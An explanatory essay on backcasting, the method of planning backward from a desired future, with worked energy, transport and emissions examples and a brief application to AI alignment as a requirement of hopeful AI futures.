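# Backcasting: Working Backward from a Desirable Future, and Whether It Keeps the Requirements of Good AI Futures in View

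## What backcasting is and where it came from

Backcasting is a planning method in which people describe a desirable future, set a date for it, and then work backward to the steps and conditions it requires. Energy researchers developed it in the 1970s, and planners have since used it mostly for sustainability problems in areas such as transport, water, food and cities. Since about 2022, groups that promote hopeful visions of artificial intelligence have also used it or similar methods.

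To see how backcasting differs from forecasting, suppose an energy ministry wants to know how much energy the country will need in 25 years. The country uses 100 units a year today, and its use has been growing by 1.5% a year. A forecaster projects that growth forward and concludes that the country will need about 145 units, so the ministry must find another 45. A backcaster starts from the future the ministry wants, in which the country runs wholly on renewable energy. The ministry's engineers think renewable sources could supply 80 units, so demand must be 65 units below the forecast. The ministry then has to work out which buildings, vehicles and factories would need to change, and how early the work would have to begin.

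Damsø, Christensen and Kjær (2014), in *Back to the Future*, made both a forecast and a backcast for the Region of Zealand, 17 municipalities in eastern Denmark. The region used 96 petajoules of energy in 2008 (a petajoule is about 278 million kilowatt-hours), and they forecast that unchecked demand would reach 187 petajoules by 2050. Their end state, the future situation from which a backcast starts, was a region that runs entirely on its own renewable energy in 2050. They could find only 129 petajoules of renewable resources for it, so the plan depended on energy savings, which they thought could bring demand down to 75 petajoules. They needed the forecast to know how large those savings had to be.

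### From soft energy paths to a named method

In the early 1970s, energy forecasters mostly extended past trends and projected fast-growing consumption, and governments planned large fossil-fuel and nuclear plants to meet it. In 1976 the American energy analyst Amory Lovins published an alternative, the "soft energy path", which led to a society with low energy demand and a growing renewable supply. Lovins assumed that present policy largely determines future demand. If so, a demand forecast is partly a forecast of the government's own choices, and a government that builds power stations to match the forecast helps make it come true. The government would do better to pick a future and look for policies that lead there, an approach Lovins called "backwards-looking analysis".

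Damsø and colleagues point to the technology forecaster Erich Jantsch as a forerunner of backcasting. In 1967, he separated exploratory forecasting from normative forecasting, in which planners set a goal for technology and organise development around it, as with the Apollo space programme. Swedish researchers were also building scenarios backward from energy goals in the 1970s, in response to the oil crisis.

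The Canadian researcher John Robinson named the method in *Energy backcasting* (1982). The paper examined the soft-path studies and proposed their procedure of setting policy goals and then determining how to meet them as a general form of policy analysis. Robinson intended backcasts not as blueprints but as a way to compare the feasibility of several energy futures and their social, environmental and political implications.

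Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass: A recipe for people who hate to predict*, extended the method to changes 20 to 100 years ahead and to national environmental and development problems, and set out a sequence of steps for applying it. Later authors still repeat the article's definition. As Geurs and van Wee (2004) quote it in *Backcasting as a Tool for Sustainable Transport Policy Making*, backcasting is concerned "not with what futures are likely to happen" but with how people can attain desirable ones. For Robinson, the backward analysis should determine whether the chosen future is physically feasible and identify the policy measures needed to reach it. The analyst may find that no route exists.

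The method then spread beyond energy. Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024), in *Consolidating backcasting*, describe a turn to sustainability from about 1985, shortly before the United Nations' Brundtland Report of 1987 made "sustainable development" a common phrase. In the early 1990s, researchers in the Netherlands, Sweden and Canada began to involve stakeholders and citizens in work previously left to experts, though the older kinds of study continued. Kishita and colleagues counted 753 papers on backcasting between 1973 and 2022. More recent work includes *Advancing backcasting for transformative water management* (van der Voorn, Quist and Loorbach, 2026).

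Backcasting became popular, but Kishita and colleagues say it is not a well-defined or standardised term. Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy (2006), in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation*, write that some studies trace their pathways back from the future, while others sketch them forward from the present with the end point in mind. The label alone is therefore weak evidence that anyone reasoned backward.

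### Where backcasting sits among scenario types

Futures researchers have proposed many ways to sort scenarios. A widely used one, from Lena Börjeson and colleagues' *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), sorts them into three categories by what the user wants to know. Each category has two subtypes, which FoAM's online guide *scenario methods* lists by name. The last column of the table below applies the categories to energy demand.

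| Category | The user's question | Subtypes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | What will happen? | Forecasts, what-if | Demand in 2050 if present growth continues |
| Explorative | What can happen? | External, strategic | Demand after a boom, a slump or an oil embargo |
| Normative | How can we reach a specific target? | Preserving, transforming | Ways to bring demand within what renewable sources supply |

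Backcasting belongs to the normative category of scenarios, usually the transforming type. Kishita and colleagues explain that a preserving scenario reaches its target within existing social and economic structures, while a transforming one has to break some of them. In Mattias Höjer's version of backcasting, the analyst checks early on whether the goal looks reachable without structural change. If it does, ordinary planning is enough and backcasting is not needed.

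"Normative" has a narrower sense here than in everyday use. Börjeson and colleagues ask how to fulfil a goal and leave open whether the goal is good. Roy Amara's earlier scheme (1981) sorted futures into probable, possible and preferable, and a future is preferable only if somebody values it. Because backcasting is normative only in the narrower sense, a team can backcast competently from an end state that many people would hate, and they won't discover this by reasoning backward from it.

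Amara's scheme also allows for futures that people prefer but that are impossible. Anyone who describes an attractive future may have picked one of these without knowing it. An exercise that stops at the description omits the backward analysis, which would test whether that future is possible.

A single study can combine these categories. The Zealand plan used a forecast to estimate the size of its savings. Geurs and van Wee worked backward from a low-emission Dutch transport system in 2030, but first built a business-as-usual scenario to see where existing trends would lead.

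### Which problems suit it

The Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg gave the standard account of when to use backcasting in the 1996 article "Essence of Backcasting". Dreborg thought it particularly useful for complex, persistent problems that need major change. Present trends should be part of the problem, because a forecast that extends them assumes that the cause of the problem will continue. Externalities, costs that fall on people other than those who cause them, are another reason to use backcasting, since markets will not correct them unaided. The horizon also has to be long enough for people to develop very different options. Climate policy meets all these conditions, while a utility's decision about how much gas to buy for next winter meets hardly any and should be based on a forecast.

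Dreborg also argued that our sense of what is reasonable can obstruct change. Planners who start from the present tend to consider only what seems possible now. Starting from a different future is meant to weaken that habit.

This affects how to judge the results. Geurs and van Wee, following Dreborg, place forecasting in the "context of justification", where researchers try to show that a claim holds, and backcasting in the "context of discovery", where people look for ideas. A forecast of 187 petajoules can turn out wrong when the year arrives, but a backcast predicts nothing, so it is not refuted if its future fails to arrive. This makes backcasting harder to grade. A fair test would be whether the exercise identified conditions that people had overlooked, and whether those conditions were indispensable.

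Backcasting may not suit every problem. Geurs and van Wee cite the view of the OECD, a group of mostly rich industrial countries, that policymakers find forecasting attractive where goals are controversial, unknown or apparently out of reach. Backcasting needs an agreed goal before it can begin, and in those cases there is none. The Cynefin Co's *Backcasting* (2012), a post by a consultancy that advises on decisions in complex situations, argues that backcasting, like forecasting, assumes that causes lead to effects in ways an analyst can trace. The published cases tend to be ones in which analysis can settle a good deal. For example, scientists and engineers can determine whether the steps of a new energy policy are physically feasible, even though nobody knows whether voters will accept it. Where causes and effects can't be traced, the chain of steps leading back from the end state may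 be little more than a story.

### What counts as a requirement

A requirement is a condition without which the end state would not be reached. "Precondition" means the same. In logical terms, a condition R is a requirement of an end state E if E implies R, so that anyone who finds R missing can conclude that E will not come about. Planners often use the word more loosely, for anything they think important, and it is worth keeping three sorts of condition apart:

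- A necessary condition is one whose absence rules out the end state: the probability of E without it is zero. Only these are requirements.
- A sufficient condition guarantees the end state: given the condition, the probability of E is one.
- A merely helpful condition makes the end state more likely, but people could reach E without it, and could have it and still fail.

The Zealand figures provide an example of each. If the narrow goal is for demand in 2050 to fit within the region's 129 petajoules of renewable resources, ignoring energy lost in conversion, then a cut of at least 58 petajoules is necessary, because projected demand is 187. Achieving the full savings potential, a cut of 112 petajoules, is sufficient but not necessary, because a smaller cut would do. A campaign that persuades households to turn down the heating is only helpful, because it saves some energy but better insulation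 could save the same amount.

A plan can meet its narrow goal without achieving the whole end state. Damsø and colleagues caution that 129 petajoules of resources against 75 of demand is a less comfortable margin than it looks, given the kind of energy the sources yield and how much of it is lost in conversion. Backcasts generally have this limit. Working backward finds necessary conditions, but a team can meet every condition on its list and still miss the end state because the list was incomplete.

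Requirements also depend on what the planners hold fixed in the end state. The cut of 58 petajoules is necessary only because the region is meant to be self-sufficient and the study rules out imported biomass. The study excludes imports because growing the biomass could displace forests or food crops elsewhere. If the region could import fuel, the requirement would disappear, even if no one had shown it was mistaken.

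A related confusion arises when several pathways lead to the same end state, a pathway being a dated sequence of events and decisions that links the present to that end state. A country might reach a carbon-free electricity supply with nuclear power or with wind and storage. Permission to build reactors is then a requirement of the nuclear pathway but not of the end state, which requires that at least one pathway be open. Listing the reactors as indispensable is therefore a mistake, but it is a worse mistake to list nothing because neither pathway is indispensable.

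### AI and existential hope

The condition that comes up most often for AI is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, even when nobody is checking. It matters most for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. Suppose an end state has AGI running hospitals and power grids on people's behalf. As with the electricity supply above, there are two ways to meet the requirement. Either the systems are aligned, or people can reliably contain those that are not.

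Many of the AI exercises draw on the idea of existential hope. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, then researchers at Oxford, introduced the term in 2015 as a counterpart to existential risk. They defined an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys most of the expected value, which is the sum of the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability. An existential eucatastrophe is an event that greatly increases expected value, and existential hope is the chance of such an event. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with emerging technologies, later named a programme that collects positive visions of the future after the phrase.

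The definition of a eucatastrophe covers events that make a good future more likely without making it any better. Suppose a civilisation has a 20% chance of a future worth 100 and otherwise faces one worth nothing, so the expected value is 20. A discovery that raises the chance to 80% raises the expected value to 80. Solving alignment could be a eucatastrophe of this sort. The concept therefore doesn't encourage people to picture the good future and overlook the dangers on the way to it, although a programme built around positive visions might still have that effect.

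AI fits much of Dreborg's list. The problem is complex, the harm from an accident would fall largely on outsiders, and many people who worry about AI see the current race between developers as part of the problem. AI fits less well on the points the critics raised. People disagree about what a good future with AI would be. Damsø and colleagues calculated how much biomass Zealand's fields could yield, but no one can yet calculate whether a method for aligning AGI will work.

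### Four ways to drop a requirement

A requirement can drop out of a vision at several points between the first workshop and the last decision, and a safeguard that works at one point may have no effect at another.

Participants may fail to list a requirement. A team in Zealand that compared only annual totals would see a supply of 129 petajoules against a demand of 75, be satisfied, and not write down that supply must also match demand on a still evening in January. Backcasting addresses this failure more directly than others, because the whole procedure consists of asking what else must be true.

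Participants in a backcasting exercise derive requirements by working backward from the end state, but organisers may also stipulate a requirement by writing it into the starting description, so that participants take it as already met. The Dutch transport study that Geurs and van Wee describe aimed to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 80% between 1990 and 2030, and it assumed that other OECD countries and the other sectors of the economy would achieve the same reductions. The assumption kept the study to a manageable size. It also meant that nobody had to work out how other governments would achieve their reductions, even though the study concluded that the targets depended on international changes in economic structures. An AI exercise that starts from a future in which researchers have solved alignment makes the same kind of assumption, but a much larger one.

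The condition may disappear when somebody retells the vision. "Zealand can live on its own renewable energy by 2050" is a fair headline for the Danish plan, but it leaves out the energy savings the plan depends on. Without them, the region would need 187 petajoules and have only 129. The full report includes the condition, but most people will see only the headline and remember an unconditional promise.

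A requirement may also stay in the text without anyone acting on it. Wilson and colleagues found backcasting "often weakly linked to policy-making in the present", and noted that researchers had written a great deal about visions and pathways but much less about how to choose the measures to start them. The Cynefin Co's post suggests one reason, which is that people agree more easily about the distant future because doing so has few political consequences. There may also be nobody with the power to act. The Region of Zealand has no significant formal authority over energy planning, so the savings its plan depends on would have to come from municipalities, utilities and state agencies that the plan does not bind.

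## Choosing the end state and deciding who chooses it

The savings in the Zealand plan depended on municipalities and utilities that the plan did not bind. Organisers of a backcast can do something about this at the start, when they decide whom to invite. They also decide what kind of end state to use, whether to have more than one, and how far ahead to set it. These decisions affect which requirements the participants can find later.

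Four projects that Wilson and colleagues compared made these choices differently. COOL and Sustainable Technology Development were Dutch national projects, SusHouse covered several European countries, and the fourth project covered the Georgia Basin, the area around Vancouver in western Canada.

| Project | End state | Form of the future | Participants | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COOL | Greenhouse gas emissions 80% lower by 2050 | Two contrasting images | Government, business, civil society, environmental groups | 2 years |
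| Sustainable Technology Development | Sustainable technology in use by 2030–50 | Visions that meet a "factor 20" target | Government, business, research bodies, public interest groups | 8 years |
| SusHouse | Sustainable households by 2050 | Scenarios of products and services | Non-governmental stakeholders | 2.5 years |
| Georgia Basin strategies project | A sustainable region in 2040 | Futures built with a computer model | Government | 6 months |

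### A target, a picture or a set of principles

A numerical target, such as COOL's 80% cut, is useful because anyone can check whether a proposed future meets it. Analysts can also calculate from it, as they did in Zealand.

The target's wording may still contain assumptions that participants never examine. The Sustainable Technology Development programme took its "factor 20" from a short formula:

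I = P × A × T

Here I is environmental impact, P is population, A is wealth per person, and T is the impact of producing and consuming one unit of wealth. The formula's users expected the world's population to double and wealth per person to grow fivefold by 2050, and they wanted to halve the total impact. T then has to fall to a twentieth of its present value:

½ × I = (2 × P) × (5 × A) × (T ÷ 20)

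Much of that factor of 20 comes from assuming that wealth per person grows fivefold. If it only doubled, a factor of 8 would be enough. Participants who start from factor 20 will look for much cleaner technology, but they have little reason to ask whether people need to be five times richer.

A descriptive picture gives people more to react to than a numerical target. Few people can tell from "80% lower emissions" whether they would like to live in that future, but they can tell from an account of how a household there washes its clothes and gets its food. A picture can also expose conflicts, as when someone who reads about a street without cars asks how a person who can't walk far will get to the doctor. In Mattias Höjer's version of backcasting, the picture is the main product. Kishita and colleagues explain that analysts usually assemble it from detailed studies of the areas that matter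 most to the goal.

Planning from a picture of the future requires people to agree on the picture. The Natural Step, a non-profit that advises organisations on sustainability, compares this kind of planning to doing a jigsaw puzzle, where everyone needs to know what the finished image looks like. It says that agreeing on one image is often "all but impossible" in a large group, and that a very specific image can stop people from thinking of better solutions. The Natural Step promotes a rival method, so it has an interest in making this criticism, but the problem is familiar to people who have served on planning committees.

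That rival method is backcasting from principles. Holmberg and Robèrt (2000), in *Backcasting from non-overlapping sustainability principles*, proposed that planners start from a few conditions that every sustainable society would have to satisfy, however its people lived. The conditions are known as the Natural Step conditions. In the current version, from the Alliance for Strategic Sustainable Development's *Framework for Strategic Sustainable Development*, they amount to this:

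1. Substances that people extract from the Earth's crust, such as fossil carbon and metals, do not keep building up in nature.
2. Substances that society produces, such as nitrogen compounds and CFCs, do not keep building up in nature.
3. People do not keep degrading nature by physical means, such as overfishing or clear-cutting forests on a large scale.
4. Society does not systematically undermine people's capacity to meet their needs.

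"Non-overlapping" means each condition covers a different kind of damage, so planners can check them one at a time. Holmberg and Robèrt also wanted principles general enough for different businesses and sectors to coordinate their plans around them. A company using the method compares its present activities with the conditions, imagines activities that would satisfy them, and looks for a strategy to move from the first to the second. IKEA and the carpet maker Interface are among the companies that have used the method.

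Suppose a haulage firm runs its lorries on diesel. Diesel adds fossil carbon to the air, so the firm fails the first condition. Switching to biofuel would fix that, but if the suppliers clear forest to grow the crop, the firm will fail the third condition. Its managers would then have to find another fuel, another supplier or a way to move goods over shorter distances. The end state doesn't specify fuels or lorries, so the managers can choose any option that meets the conditions.

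This is why Saglietti, Holmén and Holmberg (2026), in *Walking together by asking questions*, advise planners not to confuse ends with means. In their example, eliminating fossil carbon emissions is the end, and shifting from oil to biofuels is one possible means. If planners write biofuels into the end state, they will spend the exercise working out how to grow them and won't consider other ways to eliminate the emissions.

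Principles contain no quantities or dates, so the Zealand team could not have calculated its cut of 58 petajoules from them. The fourth condition is also much harder to apply than the first three, because people will disagree about what counts as a need, whereas a chemist can measure whether copper is building up in a lake. Missimer, Robert and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the possibility of a systematic and generic approach to social sustainability*, found inconsistencies and a lack of robustness in the framework's social dimension. Their finding is more persuasive because some of them had helped to develop the framework.

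Planners can combine the three forms. They might use principles to rule out bad futures, a target for calculations, and a written picture to help other people understand the result.

### One end state or several

COOL's participants worked with two images of the Netherlands in 2050, one built around market dynamics and the other around social adaptability. Both had to meet the same 80% target.

Comparing two images of the future helps people separate the requirements of a goal from those of one way of reaching it. Suppose everyone drives an electric car in one image, while in the other most people live close enough to work to walk or take a tram. Only the first requires a charging point on every street, so the goal itself does not. Both require more clean electricity, so that is more likely to be a requirement of the goal.

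The extra electricity is still only a candidate requirement, because a third image might do without it and no team can draw every possible image. Comparing images can prove only that a condition is unnecessary. It also doesn't test assumptions that the organisers have put into every image. If both Dutch images took foreign climate policy for granted, comparing them would not have shown what that policy had to be.

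Working with several end states also takes more time and may weaken commitment. Kishita and colleagues list creating a shared vision and bringing out conflicts between goals as different objectives a project might have. One end state probably suits the first better, and several suit the second. Practitioners of transition management, a Dutch approach to steering long-term change, work towards several visions at once to keep their options open. But a city about to lay tram tracks has to decide where they go, which closes off some options.

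### How far ahead to look

Most backcasts look 25 to 50 years ahead. Wilson and colleagues give more than 30 years as typical, compared with less than 5 for decision analysis, a set of methods for choosing among options in the present.

The horizon is long mainly because buildings, roads and power stations last a long time. Suppose a country's power stations each run for 40 years and their ages are evenly spread. After 10 years, only a quarter will have closed. A team with a 10-year horizon would therefore have to include the other three quarters in its end state, unless it assumed that the government would close some early. After 40 years, the country could have replaced them all.

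A short horizon also leaves present laws, budgets and office-holders in place. Participants know what the current minister will accept and plan around it, so the exercise produces an ordinary plan that extends present trends.

The range of 25 to 50 years reflects the subjects that backcasters have mostly studied. Cars wear out faster than roads, and software changes faster than either. The horizon needs to leave time for enough of the present system to change, so a shorter one might be long enough for a fast-changing technology.

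Long horizons make it harder to hold anyone responsible, because few of the officials who agree on a vision for 2050 will still be in their posts then. A distant end state therefore needs interim deadlines. Without them, its requirements can go unmet for decades before anyone has to explain why.

### From expert studies to social learning

Experts carried out the early energy backcasts. Robinson's 1990 procedure took its criteria for a desirable future from outside the analysis and didn't specify who should set them.

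There are good reasons to leave the work to experts, who can keep the numbers consistent and quickly discard futures that break physical limits. But they have no special authority on what is desirable. As Wilson and colleagues point out, the vision reflects the values of whoever takes part, and this applies to engineers as much as to anyone else.

In 2003 Robinson proposed "second generation" backcasting. Earlier backcasting was meant to show policymakers their options and what each would involve. Robinson's version was meant to produce social learning, in which non-experts come to understand the choices, and one another's preferences, by building futures together. The desired future emerged during this process instead of being an input to the analysis.

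Robinson developed the idea in the Georgia Basin Futures Project, which ran from 1999 to 2004. *Sustainability as a Problem of Design*, by Robinson, Carmichael and colleagues, describes the project. Residents used a computer model to choose how their region should develop. The model calculated the consequences, and the residents judged whether they liked them and could then change their choices. For instance, a resident who chose large houses with gardens might find that traffic and air pollution rose, and have to decide whether the houses mattered more than lighter traffic and cleaner air.

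This order of work makes people less likely to choose an impossible end state, because they see some of its trade-offs before they commit to it. But they see only the trade-offs that the modellers included, and a resident who cares about something the model leaves out can't learn about it by running the model again.

### The participatory method

Dutch researchers had been bringing stakeholders into backcasting since 1993, when the Sustainable Technology Development programme began. Jaco Quist and Philip Vergragt drew on that programme and on SusHouse for the general method they published in 2006. It has five steps:

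1. The group analyses the problem, identifies who has a stake in it, and settles what the project is for.
2. Participants construct a vision of a desirable future.
3. They work backward to find out what is necessary to reach it.
4. Researchers and participants examine the results in more detail and draw up an agenda for action.
5. The organisers try to get the results into practice and to secure follow-up.

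Lecture slides from TU Delft (2007) list three kinds of demand a project has to meet. Normative demands concern what the future must achieve, process demands concern how people take part, and knowledge demands concern what the study must find out. Organisers have to balance these, because a workshop in which everybody speaks may satisfy the process demands and still produce a vision that nobody has checked against physical limits.

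Vergragt argued in 2005 that a shared vision is not enough to secure follow-up, and that organisers also need to understand participants' interests and reasons for coming.

Participatory projects can differ in how much the participants decide. The SusHouse researchers at first expected to do all the backcasting in a single workshop, but it continued through much of the project, including the periods when the research teams were analysing and writing up the scenarios. Researchers must have made some of the decisions without the participants. Kishita and colleagues therefore recommend that organisers specify which parts of the process are open to participants and how much influence they have over each.

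### Objections to a fixed end state

Whoever writes the end state can impose one group's values on everyone else. Kishita and colleagues note that some studies start from a goal without stating for whom it is preferable. A future of dense cities without cars might suit the planners who describe it and be miserable for a plumber who carries tools between jobs. Participation helps the people who are invited, but it can't include people who will be born in 2040. The Georgia Basin strategies project brought in policymakers, while SusHouse brought in stakeholders from outside government, and each group would have missed things that the other knew.

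A fixed end state can also lock in a mistake. Suppose a government decides that half of all vehicle fuel in 2050 will come from crops. It subsidises farmers, and companies build refineries. Ten years later, researchers find that the crops are displacing forests, but thousands of people now depend on the programme and will fight to keep it. Saglietti and colleagues give a related warning that people may project present ideals into the future, or limit future change to what already seems feasible.

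Principles offer some protection. The government in this example could have committed to ending fossil emissions without degrading nature, then dropped the crops when the evidence changed. Considering several end states offers another kind of protection, because the government would have kept studying alternatives. Saglietti and colleagues describe a recent move in this direction, from driving change towards narrow goals to negotiating among several possible ones.

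Neither answer removes the problem of values. Somebody still has to choose the principles, and a general principle can hide a disagreement. Two people may agree that everyone should be able to meet their needs but disagree about whether a car is a need. If the same organisers write several end states, they are likely to overlook the same things in each.

When people can revise the end state, they can also abandon a requirement more easily. If an 80% cut proves difficult, a committee can change the goal to "substantial reductions", and the measures needed for the last 30% will no longer appear necessary. A fixed target makes that retreat visible. Planners can keep some of the benefits of each approach by letting people change the end state but making them record what they changed, why, and which requirements they dropped.

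### Who has to act

The Swedish researcher Josefin Wangel made a different criticism in 2011. Wangel examined backcasting studies and found that they concentrated on what should change, mainly technology and other physical things, and paid much less attention to how society would change and who would make the changes. Researchers might conclude that every street needs charging points by 2035 without working out whether the city, the electricity company or the residents would pay for them.

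*Governing the transition to low-carbon futures* (2011), a survey of energy scenarios for 2050, found that most studies analysed the effects of well-defined, uniform policy instruments, while fewer considered how institutions would have to change. The survey covered energy scenarios in general, so this pattern was not limited to backcasting.

One reason may be that early backcasters wrote for governments and assumed the government would act. That assumption is reasonable when a ministry can order the change, but it fails in a case like Zealand's, where the region had little authority over energy.

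Backcasters have mostly responded by trying to fill the gap. Wangel published a follow-up in the same year, *Change by whom?*, with four ways of adding actors and governance to a backcast. *The missing link* (2011) took a backcast of a country's move to low-carbon energy and added political analysis at two levels, international regimes and policy for individual sectors. The researchers concluded that this made backcasts significantly more useful, although they were judging their own approach.

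Quist's later version of the participatory method includes a "what-how-who" analysis in the third step. For the charging points, the "what" is a charger on every street, and the "how" might be a change in planning law and a subsidy. The "who" would be the parliament that has to pass the law, the finance ministry that has to pay the subsidy and the city that has to find the space. This is a practical answer to Wangel because it turns one technical requirement into several tasks and identifies who is responsible for each. But it does not give the finance ministry a reason to pay, and if nobody from the ministry took part, the ministry may not know that the plan depends on it.

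### How a requirement becomes stipulated

The wording of the end state determines how much participants have left to derive. Here are three ways to describe the same country's transport system in 2050:

| End state | What participants take as given | What they still have to work out |
|---|---|---|
| People can reach work, shops and friends, and transport adds no carbon dioxide to the air | Only the goal | How much people travel, in which vehicles, on what energy, and where the energy comes from |
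| The transport system runs on clean power | A sufficient supply of clean power | How much people travel, in which vehicles, and how the vehicles get their power |
| Everyone drives an electric car and charges it with clean power on their own street | The power, the cars and the chargers | Mainly who pays and in what order to build |

Suppose the country's cars travel 100 billion kilometres a year and an electric car uses 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilometre. If all the cars were electric, they would need 20 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If the country's clean power stations can spare only 12 billion, the country is 8 billion short. It could make up the difference with about 760 large wind turbines, each generating 10.5 million kilowatt-hours a year, or people could drive 40% less.

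Participants who start from the first description will find this shortage once they consider electric cars and add up the power needed, so they will derive the need for more power. Those who start from the second have no reason to do the sum, because the organisers have stipulated that the power is there. They may plan carefully for replacing vehicles and never mention the turbines, which the country still needs and which require sites, permits and connections to the grid.

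More generally, participants can derive only those requirements of the goal that the organisers have not already written into the end state. Adding detail to the end state creates further requirements, which the goal itself may not need. A future in which everyone has an electric car requires street chargers, for example, but the country might also reach its goal with trams and bicycles. The length of the list of requirements is therefore a poor measure of how well the exercise went, because a very detailed end state can produce a long list of which the goal needs only a few.

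"Clean power" is easy to mistake for part of the goal, as "safe AI" would be in a similar description. Wilson and colleagues borrow a distinction from decision analysis between ends objectives, which people want for their own sake, and means objectives, which matter because they help to achieve something else. People want clean power for their transport because it prevents emissions, so it is a means, and participants should have to work out how to get it.

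Organisers sometimes have good reason to stipulate a requirement. A transport ministry can't redesign the electricity supply in a two-day workshop, so it may sensibly assume there will be enough power while the energy ministry works on the supply. But somebody has to confirm that the energy ministry is working on it and planning for the same 20 billion kilowatt-hours. If it isn't, the transport team can treat "enough clean power by 2050" as a separate end state and work backward from that too.

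## Working backward from the end state to its requirements

Once a team has an end state, it has to find out what that end state requires. Many researchers have adapted the procedure that Robinson set out in 1990, which Geurs and van Wee summarise in seven steps:

1. Decide what the analysis is for, which area and period it covers, and how many scenarios to build.
2. Turn that purpose into goals and constraints, with numerical targets where possible.
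3. Describe the present system and what drives it.
4. Specify the outside conditions, such as population, economic growth and fuel prices.
5. Build the scenario, including points midway, and revise it until it is consistent.
6. Work out which policies would bring it about, and how people and institutions would have to respond.
7. Assess the social, economic and environmental impacts, compare the results with the goals, and return to steps 2, 4 or 5 if they don't match.

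For example, a country might emit 100 units of carbon dioxide a year and want its yearly emissions to be only 20 units in 40 years' time.

### Setting the goal and its boundary

The country first has to decide which emissions count. Britain made this decision badly. In 2000 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which advised the government, proposed cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 60% by 2050. This was meant to be Britain's fair share of a worldwide effort to hold the gas at about 550 parts per million of the air. But the commission worked from the national emissions inventory, which left out international flights and shipping because governments had never agreed how to divide those emissions between countries. Mander, Bows and colleagues (2008), in *The Tyndall decarbonisation scenarios*, pointed out that cutting only the inventory's emissions by 60% would therefore be inconsistent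 with the 550 parts per million target.

The commission had acknowledged the missing requirement. Government analysts estimated that international aviation would add 14 to 21 million tonnes of carbon by 2050, but they left it out of their model. The target still went into policy without that requirement.

Constraints also belong to this stage. Geurs and van Wee's Dutch transport study set its targets on environmental grounds alone and left costs for the impact assessment in step 7. The Kyoto target for the Netherlands, a 6% cut in about 20 years, was already a compromise between the environment and the economy. A team that bargains over the target at the start never finds out what the original goal would have required. Assessing costs later, as the Dutch study did, at least shows what the goal requires before anyone decides that it costs too much.

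### The present system and the outside conditions

Suppose the country's analysts divide its emissions among four sources and find a combination that adds up to 20:

| Source | Emissions now | Emissions in year 40 | What has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power stations | 40 | 2 | Nearly all electricity comes from clean sources |
| Transport | 25 | 4 | Nearly all cars and lorries are electric |
| Buildings | 20 | 2 | Electric heat pumps replace gas boilers |
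| Industry | 15 | 12 | Factories waste less fuel |
| Total | 100 | 20 | |

Two rows of this table involve moving energy use onto the electricity supply, so the country needs more clean electricity than it would take to replace its present power stations, a requirement that isn't obvious from the target.

Step 4 can change the size of the task. If the economy stays the same size over the 40 years, emissions per unit of economic activity have to fall by 80%, or 3.9% a year. If it doubles, they have to fall by 90%, or 5.6% a year. Geurs and van Wee's team took economic growth of 2 to 2.5% a year from existing national forecasts, which is reasonable because transport planners don't control the economy.

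Organisers can also assume at this step that a requirement will be met, as the Dutch team did when it assumed that other countries would cut their emissions. A team should therefore ask whether the end state depends on each outside condition. If it does, the condition belongs on the list of requirements, even if the team can only monitor it.

### Putting dates on the steps

In step 5 the analysts work backward from year 40. Cars in this country last about 15 years. If almost none may burn petrol in year 40, dealers have to sell the last petrol car by year 25. Carmakers need five years to convert their factories, so parliament has to pass the law by year 20. The analysts can do the same for boilers, power stations and the power lines that connect new wind farms to cities. Each time they ask what must be true before the step can happen, and how long that takes.

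Geurs and van Wee criticise Robinson's outline, and most of the backcasts that followed it, for paying too little attention to this timetable. They give several reasons why it matters. Renewing a whole stock of vehicles, trains, ships and aircraft takes at least 15 to 30 years. Planning for roads and housing has to start long before construction, and people then take years to change where they live and work in response. Some of the technology doesn't exist yet, and governments can't pay for every expensive measure at once. Mander and colleagues found the same omission in the two earlier British energy backcasts, which described 2050 without explaining how the country would get there.

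Without a timetable, a team can also miss a requirement that concerns the path itself. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, so the climate responds to the total that people emit over the years as well as to what they emit in year 40. Suppose emissions fall by the same percentage every year. The annual rate r that takes them from 100 to 20 in T years is:

r = 1 − (20 ÷ 100)^(1/T)

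For 40 years this gives 3.9%. If the country does nothing for the first ten years, it has only 30 left and the rate rises to 5.2%. Treating the fall as continuous, the total emitted during it is:

total = (100 − 20) × T ÷ ln(100 ÷ 20)

That comes to about 1,990 units if the fall starts at once. If it starts ten years late, the fall itself adds about 1,490 units to the 1,000 from the years before it, for a total of about 2,490.

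| | Start now | Start in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cut | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| Emissions in year 10 | 67 | 100 |
| Emissions in year 20 | 45 | 58 |
| Emissions in year 30 | 30 | 34 |
| Emissions in year 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Total over 40 years | about 1,990 | about 2,490 |

Both paths reach the end state, but the second puts a quarter more carbon dioxide into the air. If the country's share of a safe worldwide total is 2,100 units, the second path exceeds it. Each year of delay adds about 50 units, so the country has to begin within about two years. If it started later, it would have to make deeper cuts early on than this path does, or remove carbon dioxide from the air afterwards.

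The analysts would not find the two-year deadline by working back from "20 units in year 40" alone. The dates for cars have the same weakness, because a country could sell only petrol cars until year 25, then ban them and still have a clean fleet on time, even though exhaust had not fallen for 25 years. Working backward from an end point gives the latest possible date for each step, and some of those dates are too late if the total over the whole period also matters.

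### Policy, impacts and going back

In step 6 the analysts look for policies that would bring about the dated steps. In step 7 they examine the side effects. Heat pumps might raise the bills of tenants in badly insulated flats, in which case the country would need to insulate the flats first or heat them another way.

Returning to earlier steps is useful because a first attempt usually contains mistakes and sometimes finds no route to the goal. *Combining backcasting and exploratory scenarios to develop robust water strategies* (van Vliet and Kok, 2013) describes workshops on the future of fresh water held by SCENES, a European research project. Participants at Lake Peipsi in Estonia wanted to stop pollution from feeding algae growth and to bring phosphorus below 0.04 milligrams per litre, but they couldn't find a way to do it. Someone who only described a clean lake in 2050 would not have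 discovered this. A team in this position can change the target, question the outside conditions or report that it found no route.

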